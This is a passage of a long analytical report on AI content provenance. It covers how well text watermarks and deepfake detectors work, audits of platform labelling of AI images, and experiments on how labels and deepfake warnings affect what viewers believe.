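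√(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 7.

To wrongly flag only 1% of human passages of 200 tokens, the detector should require at least 117 green tokens. If the watermark raises the green share to 61%, marked passages of that length have 122 green tokens on average, and about 79% of them reach the threshold. At 400 tokens, the detector would catch about 98% of marked passages, because doubling the length doubles the expected excess of green tokens but increases the chance variation by only about 40%.

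The green half usually depends on the key and the preceding tokens, so changing one token also disrupts the signal in the next few. If someone changes a quarter of the tokens and each change also spoils the next two, only 42% of the tokens (0.75³) still carry the signal. For a 200-token text, detection then falls from 79% to about 15%.

OpenAI's own watermark, textGrain, shows much the same pattern. Rijo reports that, with a target false-positive rate of 1%, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages (roughly 150 words) and about 95% of 400-token ones. Detection was "substantially lower" for mathematics, where word choice is more limited. Changing a quarter of the words reduced detection to 17%.

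Suppose a teacher or moderator checks 1,000 passages of 200 tokens each, and 100 of them carry the watermark. The detector catches 80 of those and misses 20. It also wrongly flags about 9 of the other 900 (1%). The table shows how these numbers change if users have edited the marked passages, assuming the 17% figure applies to those passages, or if fewer passages carry the mark.

| Among 1,000 passages | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are wrong |
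|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 marked, unedited | 80 | 20 | 9 | 10% |
| 100 marked, a quarter of the words changed | 17 | 83 | 9 | 35% |
| 10 marked, unedited | 8 | 2 | 10 | 55% |

The same detector can therefore be right nine times out of ten in one setting and wrong more than half the time in another. A negative result is even less informative, because the text may come from a person, from another company's model, from ChatGPT outside the EU (where OpenAI does not add the watermark by default), or from ChatGPT output that someone edited.

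A lower false-positive rate would help a great deal. In December 2026 the French developer Mistral announced a text watermark. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* reports that its detector finds the watermark 91–95% of the time at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Among the 1,000 passages, the detector would catch more than 90 and raise about one false alarm. A teacher who checks 150 honest essays a year would falsely flag one or two a year at a 1% rate, but about one every seven years at 0.1%. These results do not prove that Mistral's method is better than OpenAI's, because detection depends heavily on the length and subject of the passages.

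Rewriting is a problem for other text watermarks too. In *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google's SynthID*, Han, Li and colleagues (2025) tested SynthID's text watermark against translation and other kinds of rewording that keep the meaning. Their proposed version, which also takes the meaning of the words into account, was more robust. They also found that the watermark's vulnerability to translation depends on how good the translation software is, so better tools may weaken watermarks even if nobody is trying to remove them.

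OpenAI has been aware of these limits for years. Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again* quotes an August 2024 Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's text watermark had been ready for about a year and that the company had debated internally whether to release it. OpenAI announced a text watermark in October 2026, in response to EU law. Its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* still calls text watermarking an early technology with "significant limitations". For now, the company lets only approved researchers and expert organisations use the detector, which reports whether a passage carries the watermark but does not identify the user.

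Companies keep their detectors private because people who can query one without limit can gradually learn how to defeat it. But this also means that a student or journalist accused of using AI cannot run the test that might clear them.

Text watermarks look more useful against undisclosed AI essays than against the abuse that companies promised to fight. A scam text message rarely reaches 150 words, and a fraudster who translates it for victims in another country may accidentally erase the mark.

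### Content that carries no mark

Someone who makes the picture of the polling station with an open-weight model can leave out every mark. The only technical option left is software that looks for traces of AI in the picture itself, such as unnatural textures. Developers train these detectors on large numbers of real and AI-made examples.

Detectors for unmarked text assume that AI output differs from human work in some detectable way, and developers of generative models are working to remove the differences. Fairoze, Garg and Jha argue that these detectors will therefore make more errors as the models improve. A watermark avoids this problem because the developer deliberately adds a detectable difference.

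For pictures and video, Young and colleagues estimate that Microsoft's detectors could be about 95% accurate when the generator is known and nobody has tried to fool the detector. They describe this figure as speculation. Off-the-shelf image detectors scored below 70% on difficult test images. Pictures in which AI has changed only one part are harder to detect, and will probably become more common as phones and editing programs add AI features.

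A detector that is right 95% of the time can still give many false warnings when most pictures are real. Suppose a newspaper checks 10,000 pictures from readers, of which 500 are AI-made, and the detector is 95% accurate on both kinds. It catches 475 of the AI-made pictures but also wrongly flags 475 of the 9,500 real photographs, so half of its warnings are false. Such a warning could justify phoning the photographer, but not calling the picture a fake in print.

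Deliberate attacks make detectors much worse. In research that the Microsoft team cites, the share of deepfakes caught often fell below 70% and sometimes below 30%. In Microsoft's own experiments, training a detector on manipulated images in advance cut the success rate of one kind of attack from 41% to 2%. The team expects this training to stop less sophisticated attackers. It also advises companies to give detectors only to trusted partners and to limit how often those partners can use them.

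Young and colleagues also point out that the better a detector gets, the more people will believe it when it is wrong. A fake that passes a famously accurate detector may do more damage than one that nobody checked. To prove that a real photograph is real, they trust only a digital signature on the original file. That helps photographers with a suitable device, such as Google's Pixel 10 phone or recent cameras from Nikon, Leica and Canon, but not a witness who filmed an atrocity on an old phone.

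Cloned voices are especially difficult to detect because a detector has to work across different languages, accents, ages and recording qualities, as well as the compression on a phone line. Young and colleagues suggest combining voice checks with strong authentication, so that callers also have to prove their identity another way. A company could require a second confirmation through a separate channel before any large transfer. That would have protected the employee in Hong Kong even if no software had detected the fake faces and voices on the call.

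## Whether platforms label marked content and the public can check it

Even a mark that the generator adds correctly may never reach the viewer. Suppose the file with the polling-station picture has both Content Credentials and a watermark. The person who made it may save it in a phone app that drops the credentials. The platform may look for a kind of mark that the file doesn't have. Or it may read the mark but not tell users, or put the label in a description that viewers have to tap to open. Platforms also commonly delete credentials during upload, so anyone who downloads the picture and posts it elsewhere passes on a file without them.

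Journalists and researchers have tested these steps since 2025, mostly by uploading AI-made files and checking whether platforms label them. Platforms now label much more than they did, but they still seem to miss most of the realistic fakes that appear in searches on subjects such as war and floods.

### How many generators mark their output

*Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) examined 50 widely used image generators. The researchers made at least two pictures with each, including one of a PhD student and one obvious deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then read the documentation, inspected the files and ran the publicly available detectors. Nineteen of the 50 generators (38%) used machine-readable marks, and five of those marked only some of their pictures. The researchers would have missed any watermark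 that the company had not documented and no public detector could read, so the true number may be somewhat higher.

Eight of the ten companies that ran their own models marked their pictures, compared with 11 of the other 40. Many of those 40 were apps built on another company's model, and the developer's mark often did not carry over. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI's video generator Sora added Content Credentials to clips made in its own app but not to clips made with its version for software developers, according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). On Hugging Face, a site where developers share open-weight models, only two of the ten generators that Rijsbosch and colleagues tried marked anything.

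Only nine of the 50 put a visible notice on the picture, and users of five of those nine could remove it by ticking a box or paying for a subscription.

*Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026), a September 2026 audit, found machine-readable marks in 15 of 17 files made with ten popular tools. The improvement over the earlier count is smaller than it looks, because most of the ten tools came from companies with their own models. In a fair comparison, eight of ten generators marked their output in 2025 and nine of ten did in 2026. The audit doesn't show whether the small apps, where most of the gaps were, have improved since the European and Californian duties began in August.

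### Why one platform labels a file and another doesn't

In October 2025 The Washington Post posted a Sora video, with its Content Credentials intact, to eight social platforms. All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was not real, with a note in the description that read "Altered or synthetic content" and did not mention AI. A test of one video can't give a failure rate. TikTok and LinkedIn had said they would use Content Credentials to label AI video, while Meta and Pinterest had said this only about images. Google, which owns YouTube, replied that adoption "will take time".

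Indicator ran a larger test the same month. Over three weeks it published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled 169, or 33%. Pinterest did best, with 55%. TikTok labelled videos from its own AI tool but no others, and Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings and said, without going on the record, that labelling was still in progress. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helps to run C2PA, said many platforms read the credentials but sometimes use them only internally.

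Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 files from Google, Meta and OpenAI, and every platform except Instagram had improved. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Google was also adding credentials more consistently. Indicator found that labelling depended on the generator, the platform and the device used for the upload. The device may matter because some phone apps save a new copy of a file before sending it.

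IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, explained many of the other failures. Meta AI wrote a simple, unsigned tag into the picture's ordinary metadata instead of attaching Content Credentials. LinkedIn read credentials but not the tag, so it labelled everything from Google and OpenAI and nothing from Meta. Pinterest read the tag and OpenAI's credentials but could not interpret Google's, which used a different version of the C2PA standard. Instagram read the tag but not the credentials.

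LinkedIn apparently recognised every file from two of the three generators and Pinterest every file from a different pair, so LinkedIn's 67% is not the chance that it would recognise any given file. Someone who posts a Meta AI picture on LinkedIn would get no label however often they tried. Such failures should be fairly easy to fix, because platforms need only check for both kinds of mark and generators need only add both.

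Instagram appears to have fixed its part of the problem by September. For their audit that month, Rijsbosch and colleagues posted their 17 files from a new account and checked for labels 24 hours later. (YouTube received only the eight videos.)

| Platform | Labelled in March 2026 (Indicator) | Labelled in September 2026 (Rijsbosch and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
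| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 | 14 of 17 |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 |

The columns are not directly comparable because the September files came from more generators. But Instagram labelled all five September files from Meta, Google and OpenAI, the three companies in the March test, which would be very unlikely if it still ignored Content Credentials.

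Other platforms still labelled content inconsistently. TikTok says it reads C2PA data, but it did not label either file from OpenAI. YouTube did not label OpenAI's video in September, although it had labelled everything from the company in March. The September video came from a tool for developers, so its marks may have been different. Only files from Google's Gemini were labelled on every platform.

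The four platforms labeled 36 of 59 uploads. Excluding files from Luma, the only tool that added just a visible watermark, they labeled 34 of 52, or 65%. They missed about a third of the files that had a machine-readable mark, even though nobody had cropped the files, taken screenshots of them or tried to remove the mark.

The researchers also downloaded their posts to see which marks remained. Most of the original metadata was gone, but Google's and OpenAI's checking tools could still recognise their own companies' files, which suggests the watermarks had survived. TikTok was the only platform that consistently wrote its own AI label into the file so that the next platform could read it.

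### Realistic fakes in search results

Upload tests show what platforms do with files straight from a generator. To find out what viewers see, Rijsbosch and colleagues also collected 10,722 public posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in August 2026. They searched for 15 words related to public risks, such as "flood", "war" and "trump", and five related to AI, such as "madewithai". They then checked a random sample of 500 posts by hand for deepfakes, which they defined, following EU guidelines, as realistic fakes that viewers could take for real, whether or not they are abusive.

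The researchers found 43 deepfakes among the 400 posts from the risk-related searches. Platforms had labelled 14 of them, or 33%. With so few cases, sampling error alone could plausibly put the true share anywhere from 20% to 48%. The researchers counted a post as AI-made only when they saw clear signs, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes. They found no such signs in five posts that the platforms had labelled.

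Posts from the AI-related searches had labels much more often. People who write "madewithai" under a video are presumably more willing to disclose that they used AI and less likely to remove the video's marks. This supports the critics' prediction that labels mostly end up on honest users' work, although the researchers could not tell who had added each label. The unlabelled fakes also had sizeable audiences, with a median of 160,000 views among the deepfakes with a public view count.

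Some labels are also easy to miss. On Instagram, 40% of the labels in the full sample appeared only in the post's description, which takes one or two taps to open. On YouTube, 18% did, which may be deliberate. According to YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* (2026), realistic AI content now gets a label on or directly below the video, and only cartoons and minor alterations are labeled in the description. TikTok and X showed all their labels directly.

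Platforms now do much more of the labelling themselves. An August 2025 AI Forensics audit of TikTok accounts that automatically post AI content found that creators had labelled 30% of the posts and TikTok only 1%. In the 2026 sample, creators had added 37% of TikTok's labels, and TikTok presumably added most of the rest.

The companies' own figures cannot show such changes. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) reports that over 29 days in October 2024, users saw labels on more than 330 million pieces of content on Instagram alone. Seventeen months later, Instagram failed to label six out of seven of Indicator's AI images. Both figures can be right, because Meta did not estimate how much AI content had no label.

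### When the uploader doesn't disclose

If a file has no mark and its creator doesn't disclose the use of AI, the platform has to detect it some other way. In May 2026, YouTube began labeling videos that its systems judge to be realistic AI content, even if the creator has not disclosed it. In the 2026 audit, labels were much more common on YouTube videos uploaded after June than on earlier ones. But creators can remove a label they think is wrong, unless the video came from YouTube's own tools or its C2PA data shows that it is entirely AI-made. This protects people who filmed something real, but it also lets a deceiver who has removed the C2PA data remove the label.

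*Facebook expands AI disclosures* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that on 2 December Meta stopped recommending realistic AI content on Facebook if it detects the content and the creator has not labelled it. Creators can restore a post's reach by adding the label or asking for a review, but Meta limits the whole page of those who repeatedly fail to disclose. Instagram introduced a similar rule on the same day and conceded that its systems "may not always get this right" (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*).

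Losing recommendations hurts an account that depends on viral videos, but it matters much less to someone who sends a fake nude to a victim's colleagues. The penalty also applies only to fakes that Meta's systems detect.

More detection will also put more false labels on real photographs. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of platforms' written rules, found that only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, let people appeal when human-made work is wrongly labelled as AI. YouTube's opt-out and Meta's reviews are therefore an improvement. Hutchinson (2026), in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*, reports that X was testing automatic detection of AI posts in November.

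Businesses don't reliably disclose AI use either. Resemble AI studied Facebook and Instagram advertisements from 509 brands and flagged 3,379 files as AI-made, but only two of them disclosed it (Rijo, 2026, *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use*). Because Resemble AI sells detection software, it has an interest in finding undisclosed AI. But even if half of its flags were wrong and both disclosures were among the correct ones, only about one in 850 AI-made files would have carried a disclosure.

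### From a thousand pictures to a label

The audits provide some real figures for the three steps from a mark to a label. The table shows the result of multiplying the shares for each step, starting with 1,000 AI pictures, in three situations.

| Source of the pictures | Marked | Mark survives until upload | Platform adds a label | Pictures labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generators like the 50 tested in 2025 | 38% | 80% (assumed) | 65% | About 200 |
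| Popular tools like the ten tested in 2026 | 88% | 80% (assumed) | 65% | About 460 |
| People trying to deceive | 20% (assumed) | 50% (assumed) | 65% | 65 |

The 38%, 88% and 65% come from the two studies by Rijsbosch and colleagues. The other figures are guesses, because nobody has measured how many marks survive ordinary sharing or how often deceivers use tools that add them. The 38% is a share of generators rather than pictures. The largest generators usually add marks and probably make most of the pictures, so the first row is likely too low. If 40% of the labels were hidden in descriptions, as on Instagram, viewers would see about 275 of the 460 without tapping.

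If every platform read every surviving mark, the second row would rise from 460 to about 700, but the third only from 65 to 100. If deceivers instead used tools that marked 88% of their output, and nothing else changed, the third row would rise to about 290. Better reading by platforms therefore mostly helps with content from people who weren't hiding anything. For deceivers' content, it matters more how easily they can find a tool that adds no marks.

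The 33% found in search results is compatible with the 6.5% in the third row. The search results included labels from creators and from detection systems that don't need a mark, and many people who post realistic fakes are not trying to fool anyone.

### Public tools for checking images

A voter who sees no label on the polling-station picture could check it with a tool from the company whose generator made it. In October 2025 this was hardly possible, because OpenAI kept its watermark detector for internal use and Google had not opened its detector to the public. Since August 2026, California has required AI companies with at least a million users to offer a free checking tool.

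Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports on a test that it ran that month with WITNESS, a human rights organisation. The test covered 13 companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Midjourney and the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs. Seven did not appear to have a dedicated public detector. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised every image from the company's own generator. Some of the seven may have added a detector since, because the EU gave systems already on the market until 2 December to make their output detectable.

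The tools for checking whether content is AI-generated have gaps, and EBU (2026), the association of European public broadcasters, describes the main ones in a guide for journalists. Anyone can ask Google's Gemini whether a picture was made with Google's AI, but Gemini failed to recognise a Google-made picture that someone had photographed on a screen. OpenAI's tool does not accept video. In July, Reuters found that Meta's detector missed some of Meta's own images after they were cropped. Meta said the tool was a preview and the watermark should survive common edits, though heavy cropping might destroy it. This is a serious weakness because people often crop pictures before sharing them.

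Each of these companies' tools recognises only its own company's content, so the voter would have to try them one after another. Suppose the voter thinks there is a 50% chance that the picture is AI-made. Suppose also that the available tools cover the generators behind 60% of AI pictures, recognise 80% of the pictures from those generators, and never flag a real photograph. Together they would catch 48% of AI pictures (0.6 × 0.8). If none of them found anything, the chance that the picture is AI-made would fall only to 34%:

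(0.5 × 0.52) / (0.5 × 0.52 + 0.5) ≈ 0.34.

These figures are invented. A negative result would be even less reassuring if the picture came from someone who had deliberately chosen a tool that doesn't mark its output. A positive result is far more useful. If OpenAI's tool finds OpenAI's watermark, a journalist has good reason to believe the company's AI made or altered the picture.

### Public tools for checking text

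People have fewer ways to check where text came from. Byrne (2026) reported in EUobserver on 2 December that large technology companies were struggling to let people check whether text came from their tools. Scott Aaronson, a former OpenAI researcher, told EUobserver he was "gratified" that the EU's AI Act had passed but "disappointed" that the public still had no effective detector. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, points out that the duties in California's law cover images, video and audio but not text.

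Mike Masnick objects that a watermark doesn't show how somebody used AI, a problem that would remain even with a working detector. CREATe, a British copyright research centre, quotes Anthropic's warning that its mark shows only that Claude "may have" processed a text, and that the result is "not fully conclusive".

Outsiders also have no right to test how often such detectors are wrong. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) notes that the EU's law requires companies to make AI content detectable, but does not require a shared test of the marks, an independent audit or a detector outside the company's control. If a detector wrongly flags a student's work, the student may therefore have to rely on an error rate that the company measured itself.

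## Whether labels and public education change what people believe

A label helps only if viewers draw the right conclusion from it. In most experiments, labels make people believe fakes somewhat less. They also make people doubt true stories with AI-generated pictures, and many viewers hold a fake video against the person in it even after accepting that it is fake.

### What "AI-generated" means

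Labels can describe how a picture was made (process labels, such as "AI-generated") or warn people not to believe what it seems to show (harm labels, such as "Misleading").

Whether a picture is AI-generated doesn't determine whether the claim made with it is true. Suppose a river floods a polling station, and a local newspaper without a photographer illustrates the story with an AI picture. The label "AI-generated" would be correct, and so would the story. Someone could also post a genuine photograph of a flood from ten years ago and claim that it was taken this morning. The claim would be false, but the picture should not get an AI label.

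Platforms mostly use process labels, because software can apply them by reading a mark. A harm label requires somebody to check the claim.

### How much the wording matters

Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, tested both kinds of label on 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each person saw one social media post with an AI image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. The post had either no label or one of several labels. Participants said how likely they were to share the post, did an unrelated task as a distraction, and then rated how much they believed the post's claim.

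Every label lowered belief. The researchers measured the effects in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much people's answers vary. In the first experiment, "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.14 SD and "Manipulated" lowered it by 0.27 SD. If answers follow a bell curve, these drops move a typical person from the middle of the unlabelled group to about the 44th and 39th percentiles, respectively. In the second experiment, a label that combined "AI-generated" with a warning that the image could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34 SD.

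The plain "AI-generated" label had no clear effect on how willing people said they were to share the post (the estimates, −0.04 SD and −0.07 SD, could both be due to chance). The other three labels in the first experiment did reduce stated willingness to share. People also share posts they find funny or infuriating, so a label that only says how a post was made may make viewers believe a fake slightly less without reducing how many people see it.

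These effects may be smaller in ordinary use. Some participants said they missed the label at first, even though they had only one post to look at. Because every post in the experiments was misleading, the results cannot show whether labels make people more discerning or just more suspicious.

### True stories with AI pictures

In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) asked 1,354 people in the US and the EU to judge 24 posts each. Half of the claims were true, and half of the pictures were AI-made. One group saw no labels, another saw a label on every AI picture, and for the last group the researchers deliberately mislabeled a third of the posts.

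People took a label to mean that a claim was false and, to some extent, took the lack of one to mean that it was true. The best outcome would have been for labels to make people think harder about every claim, but that didn't happen.

| Type of post | Effect of labels on belief | Did it help? |
|---|---|---|
| False claim, AI picture | Lower | Yes |
| True claim, AI picture | Lower | No |
| False claim, human-made picture | Higher | No |
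| True claim, human-made picture | No clear change | – |

Labels helped slightly. People correctly rejected false claims with AI pictures 84.9% of the time when the picture had a label and 82.1% of the time when it did not.

To measure how well people could tell true claims from false ones overall, Höltervennhoff and colleagues used a score called sensitivity:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*).

Here *H* is the share of true claims that a person accepts, *F* is the share of false claims they accept, and *z* converts each share into a position on a bell curve. Someone who guesses scores 0. People averaged 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. For someone equally inclined to answer "true" or "false", that is roughly the difference between getting 59% and 58% right. The difference was only just statistically significant, but there was no sign of the improvement that legislators hope for.

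Outside the experiment, labels probably discredit few true news stories for now. Most news agencies do not yet use realistic AI images, and the researchers found so few true claims posted with AI pictures that they had to write most of those in the study themselves. The extra belief in genuine photographs with false captions is more worrying, because these are a common form of misinformation.

A larger study supports the finding on true claims. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, a preprint on two experiments with 11,044 people, reports that labels on political news posts reduced both belief and willingness to share, even when the claims were true. The Debrief describes a study of science posts in which an AI label made false information seem more credible and correct information less credible. The effect on false posts differs from the results of the other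 experiments and would need to be replicated before anyone relied on it.

Labels have less effect when the content is an argument. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans messages about policies such as drug imports and pay for college athletes, and the messages were just as persuasive with an AI label. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), a label made a news article seem less accurate but did not significantly change support for the policy it described. This is reasonable, because the quality of an argument for importing cheaper drugs doesn't depend on who wrote it, whereas a picture of a flood is evidence only if the flood happened.

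### Whether unlabelled pictures gain trust

Critics predicted that people would trust unlabelled pictures too much once other pictures had labels. *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, 2026) tested this on 877 German Instagram users in April 2025. Each person saw 12 Instagram-style posts, six with real photographs and six with AI images, and rated whether the event in each post had happened. In two of the three groups, three of the six AI images were labelled either "AI-generated" or "Misleading".

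On a scale from 0 to 1, either label reduced belief in the labelled image by about 0.09, or a little over a quarter of a standard deviation (SD). Belief in unlabelled images rose by 0.019, or 0.057 SD, as critics had predicted, but this rise was only about a fifth as large as the drop for labelled images. Most of the extra trust seems to have gone to real photographs, where it was warranted. For unlabelled AI images alone, belief rose by 0.011, which could be due to chance, though the study was too small to be sure.

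These figures give a rough idea of how many AI pictures platforms must label to do more good than harm. If they label a share *s* of AI pictures, average belief in AI pictures changes by

−0.091*s* + 0.019(1 − *s*),

which is zero when *s* is about 17%. With the lower estimate of 0.011, the break-even point is about 11%. Platforms had labelled a third of the realistic fakes in the August 2026 audit, comfortably above both. But if labels reach only 6.5% of the pictures from people trying to deceive, as in the earlier example, they make those pictures slightly more believable on average. The formula assumes that the extra trust is the same however rarely people see a label. It is probably weaker when labels are rare, because people then have less reason to read anything into a missing one.

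Not every experiment finds that labelling some content makes people trust unlabelled content more. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports this effect, but an earlier study of text headlines, discussed by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, did not find it. One possible remedy is to label genuine content too. Pawelczyk and colleagues note that in an older experiment with fact-checked headlines, putting a "Verified" label on true headlines removed the extra trust in unlabelled ones.

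### Viewers who know that a video is fake

In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) ran three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 people, to test whether a deepfake video still influences viewers who have seen and fully accepted a warning that it is fake.

In the first two experiments, Americans watched what looked like secret footage of John Carter, an invented local official, admitting that he had taken a bribe. Some saw a deepfake and others a real recording of an actor. In a control group, the sound of a slot machine drowned out the incriminating words. Before the video, some people read that it "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video", while others read only a general reminder that deepfakes exist. The table shows how many people in the second experiment thought Carter was guilty and gave the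 video as a reason.

| Warning before the video | Deepfake | Real video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 89.7% |
| General reminder that deepfakes exist | 62.5% | 82.1% |
| This video is a deepfake | 47.1% | 65.8% |

In the control group, the figure was 10.4%. The specific warning therefore removed about half of the deepfake's influence:

(86.5 − 47.1) / (86.5 − 10.4) ≈ 52%.

The third experiment, in which a vegan influencer seems to confess to eating meat, had a similar result. The figure fell from 87.5% without a warning to 56% with one.

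Some of these people may not have believed the warning. But even among those who were warned and said the video was a deepfake, between 45% and 54% in each experiment still used it to conclude that the person was guilty. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, a related study, used a deepfake of a witness accusing someone else of a crime. Giving viewers further reasons to distrust the witness did not make the warning more effective.

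The groups were small. Only 34 people saw the deepfake with the specific warning in the second experiment, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 64%. Carter is also fictional, and people who knew nothing else about him may have treated the video as part of the story they were supposed to judge, an ambiguity Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge. Voters usually know more about a national politician, which may make it easier to disregard a fake confession. A little-known local candidate is more like Carter, so the experiment may be a better guide to how a labelled fake would affect someone like Cara Hunter.

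The right-hand column shows that when people read that the real video was a deepfake, the share who held it against Carter fell by about 24 percentage points. This gives an idea of how much a guilty person could gain by claiming that genuine footage is fake.

### Labels on real platforms

The field evidence is about engagement (likes, comments and shares) rather than belief. In *Made with AI*, Carney, Riveros and Tully (2024) compared TikTok posts from before and after the platform required creators to disclose AI-generated content. They analysed about 1.1 million posts from 8,650 accounts and found that disclosure reduced likes by 7–8%, according to a newsletter summary, Science Says' *"Made with AI" gets lower engagement*.

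This does not mean that the labels protected anyone from deception. In follow-up experiments, Carney and colleagues found that viewers felt less connected to creators who disclosed AI use, partly because they thought those creators had made less effort. Wariness of artificial content did not explain the drop, so an animator who was not trying to deceive anyone would also lose likes. Copenhagen Business School's *AI labels reduce social media engagement* reports the same pattern in experiments that varied only the label. The drop was smaller for content that AI had only enhanced.

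These results may be consistent with those of Wittenberg and colleagues, who found no clear effect of an "AI-generated" label on sharing. A 7% drop could be too small for their survey to detect, and people who follow a creator on TikTok may care more about effort than people who see a stranger's news post.

Rijsbosch and colleagues raise the more practical concern that lower engagement discourages creators from disclosing AI use. Creators who disclose it lose some of their audience, which they would keep if they said nothing and nobody noticed. Meta's new limits on undisclosed AI content reverse this incentive for the posts that Meta detects.

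Platforms could measure belief directly by hiding labels from a random group of users for a month, then asking those users and everyone else whether they believe claims that had circulated with AI pictures.

### Harms that do not depend on belief

No label, however worded, would help the woman whose colleague made a fake nude of her, because the picture harms her even when everyone knows it is fake. The same is true of sexual images of children and pictures made to frighten or degrade someone. These victims need a tool that won't generate the image, or a platform that quickly takes it down.

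A label could prevent losses from fraud, but it may never reach the victim, because a phone call that uses a cloned voice does not pass through a social network that could label it.

### Telling real pictures from AI pictures

Public education, the sixth part of Microsoft's plan, is meant to prepare people for fakes that have no label. Most people are not good at spotting fakes, which is the obvious skill to teach.

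Microsoft used an online quiz called "Real or Not" to test whether people can identify AI-generated images. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) lists the resulting study, by Roca and colleagues, as one of three suggesting that people do only slightly better than guessing. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) describes a large study across several countries in which people often did no better than chance at identifying AI-generated images, audio and text.

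People did better in other tests. In *Seeing is not always believing* (2023), they judged 61.3% of images correctly. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), they recognised 76% of AI images and 74% of real photographs. The two studies used different pictures, so the higher scores in 2025 don't show that people improved. Accuracy depends heavily on which pictures are used, and in the 2025 study it ranged from 32% to 99% on individual AI images. That study's average also includes images with obvious faults, which a careful deceiver would discard.

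People also misjudge real photographs. In that study, only 28% recognised the hardest one as authentic. Even average accuracy, 76% on AI pictures and 74% on real ones, would cause many false alarms in an ordinary feed. If 50 of 1,000 pictures were AI-made, someone with that accuracy would catch 38 of them and wrongly suspect 247 of the 950 real ones.

Many people also overestimate their ability to spot AI-generated content. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of the research, cites a study in which people could not tell deepfake videos from real ones but thought they could do so better than they did. About 60% of people in a survey by the security company Trend Micro said they could identify deepfakes, according to Digiday's *Microsoft report highlights AI efforts around election misinformation and harmful deepfakes*. Höltervennhoff and colleagues correctly labelled every AI picture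 they showed to some participants, yet 67% of these participants thought they had noticed AI pictures without a label, though the question itself may have suggested this to them.

### Whether training helps

In Clark and Lewandowsky's summary, the few earlier experiments on teaching people about deepfakes had mixed results. Some lessons made people less willing to share a deepfake, or weakened the effect of its false message. Others left people as easy to deceive as before, but made them distrust real videos or online news in general.

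Their own general reminder, "Please be aware of the existence of deepfake videos", is a very short version of such a lesson. It made people less sure that Carter was guilty, but no more likely to recognise the deepfake. On a scale from −3 to +3, the average guilt rating fell from 2.14 to 0.73 for the deepfake and from 2.18 to 1.49 for the real video. With groups of about 40 people, the larger fall for the deepfake could be due to chance. The reminder seems to have made people doubt both videos without helping them tell the two apart. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against generic warnings altogether.

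This is awkward for Microsoft because Brad Smith's lesson, that people can't believe every video they see, is also a generic warning. A good course might teach people which videos to doubt. But a course could raise detection of fakes from 60% to 80% while raising wrongful suspicion of real videos from 20% to 40%. It would look successful if tested only on fakes, but its students would have become more suspicious and hardly any better at telling real videos from fake ones.

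It is also unclear whether any benefit would last until an election months later, because people in these three experiments read the warning, watched the video and answered the questions in well under 15 minutes. Lessons about visual faults, such as badly drawn hands, will also go out of date as image generators improve.

Some public education doesn't require people to detect fakes. Anyone who gets an urgent request for money can hang up and call back on a number they already have. This works however good the cloned voice is, and it doesn't make people doubt genuine recordings. Höltervennhoff and colleagues want platforms to teach people that an AI label indicates a picture's origin, not whether the claim is true, but nobody yet knows whether this would fix the side effects they found.

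Derek Leben, who teaches business ethics at Carnegie Mellon University, supports Microsoft's call for more public awareness. But he told Digiday that a focus on governments and users could draw attention away from the companies' responsibility. He argued that if the goal is to stop people being fooled, labels should be prominent and require less work from viewers.

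## Whether reporting channels get abusive content removed

A woman who finds a fake nude of herself online has two main ways to get it removed. She can report the post and wait for a moderator to decide, or she can send a fingerprint of the image to a shared database, which participating services use to find and block copies. The database can only block images that somebody has already submitted. Reports work only if the platform acts on them. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, found that X ignored every report of non-consensual nudity in their test, but removed the same pictures within about a day when the complaint was about copyright.

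Since May 2026, US law has required platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request. Most large platforms now have a form for such requests, but there is much less evidence on how often submitting one gets the image removed.

### What happens to a report

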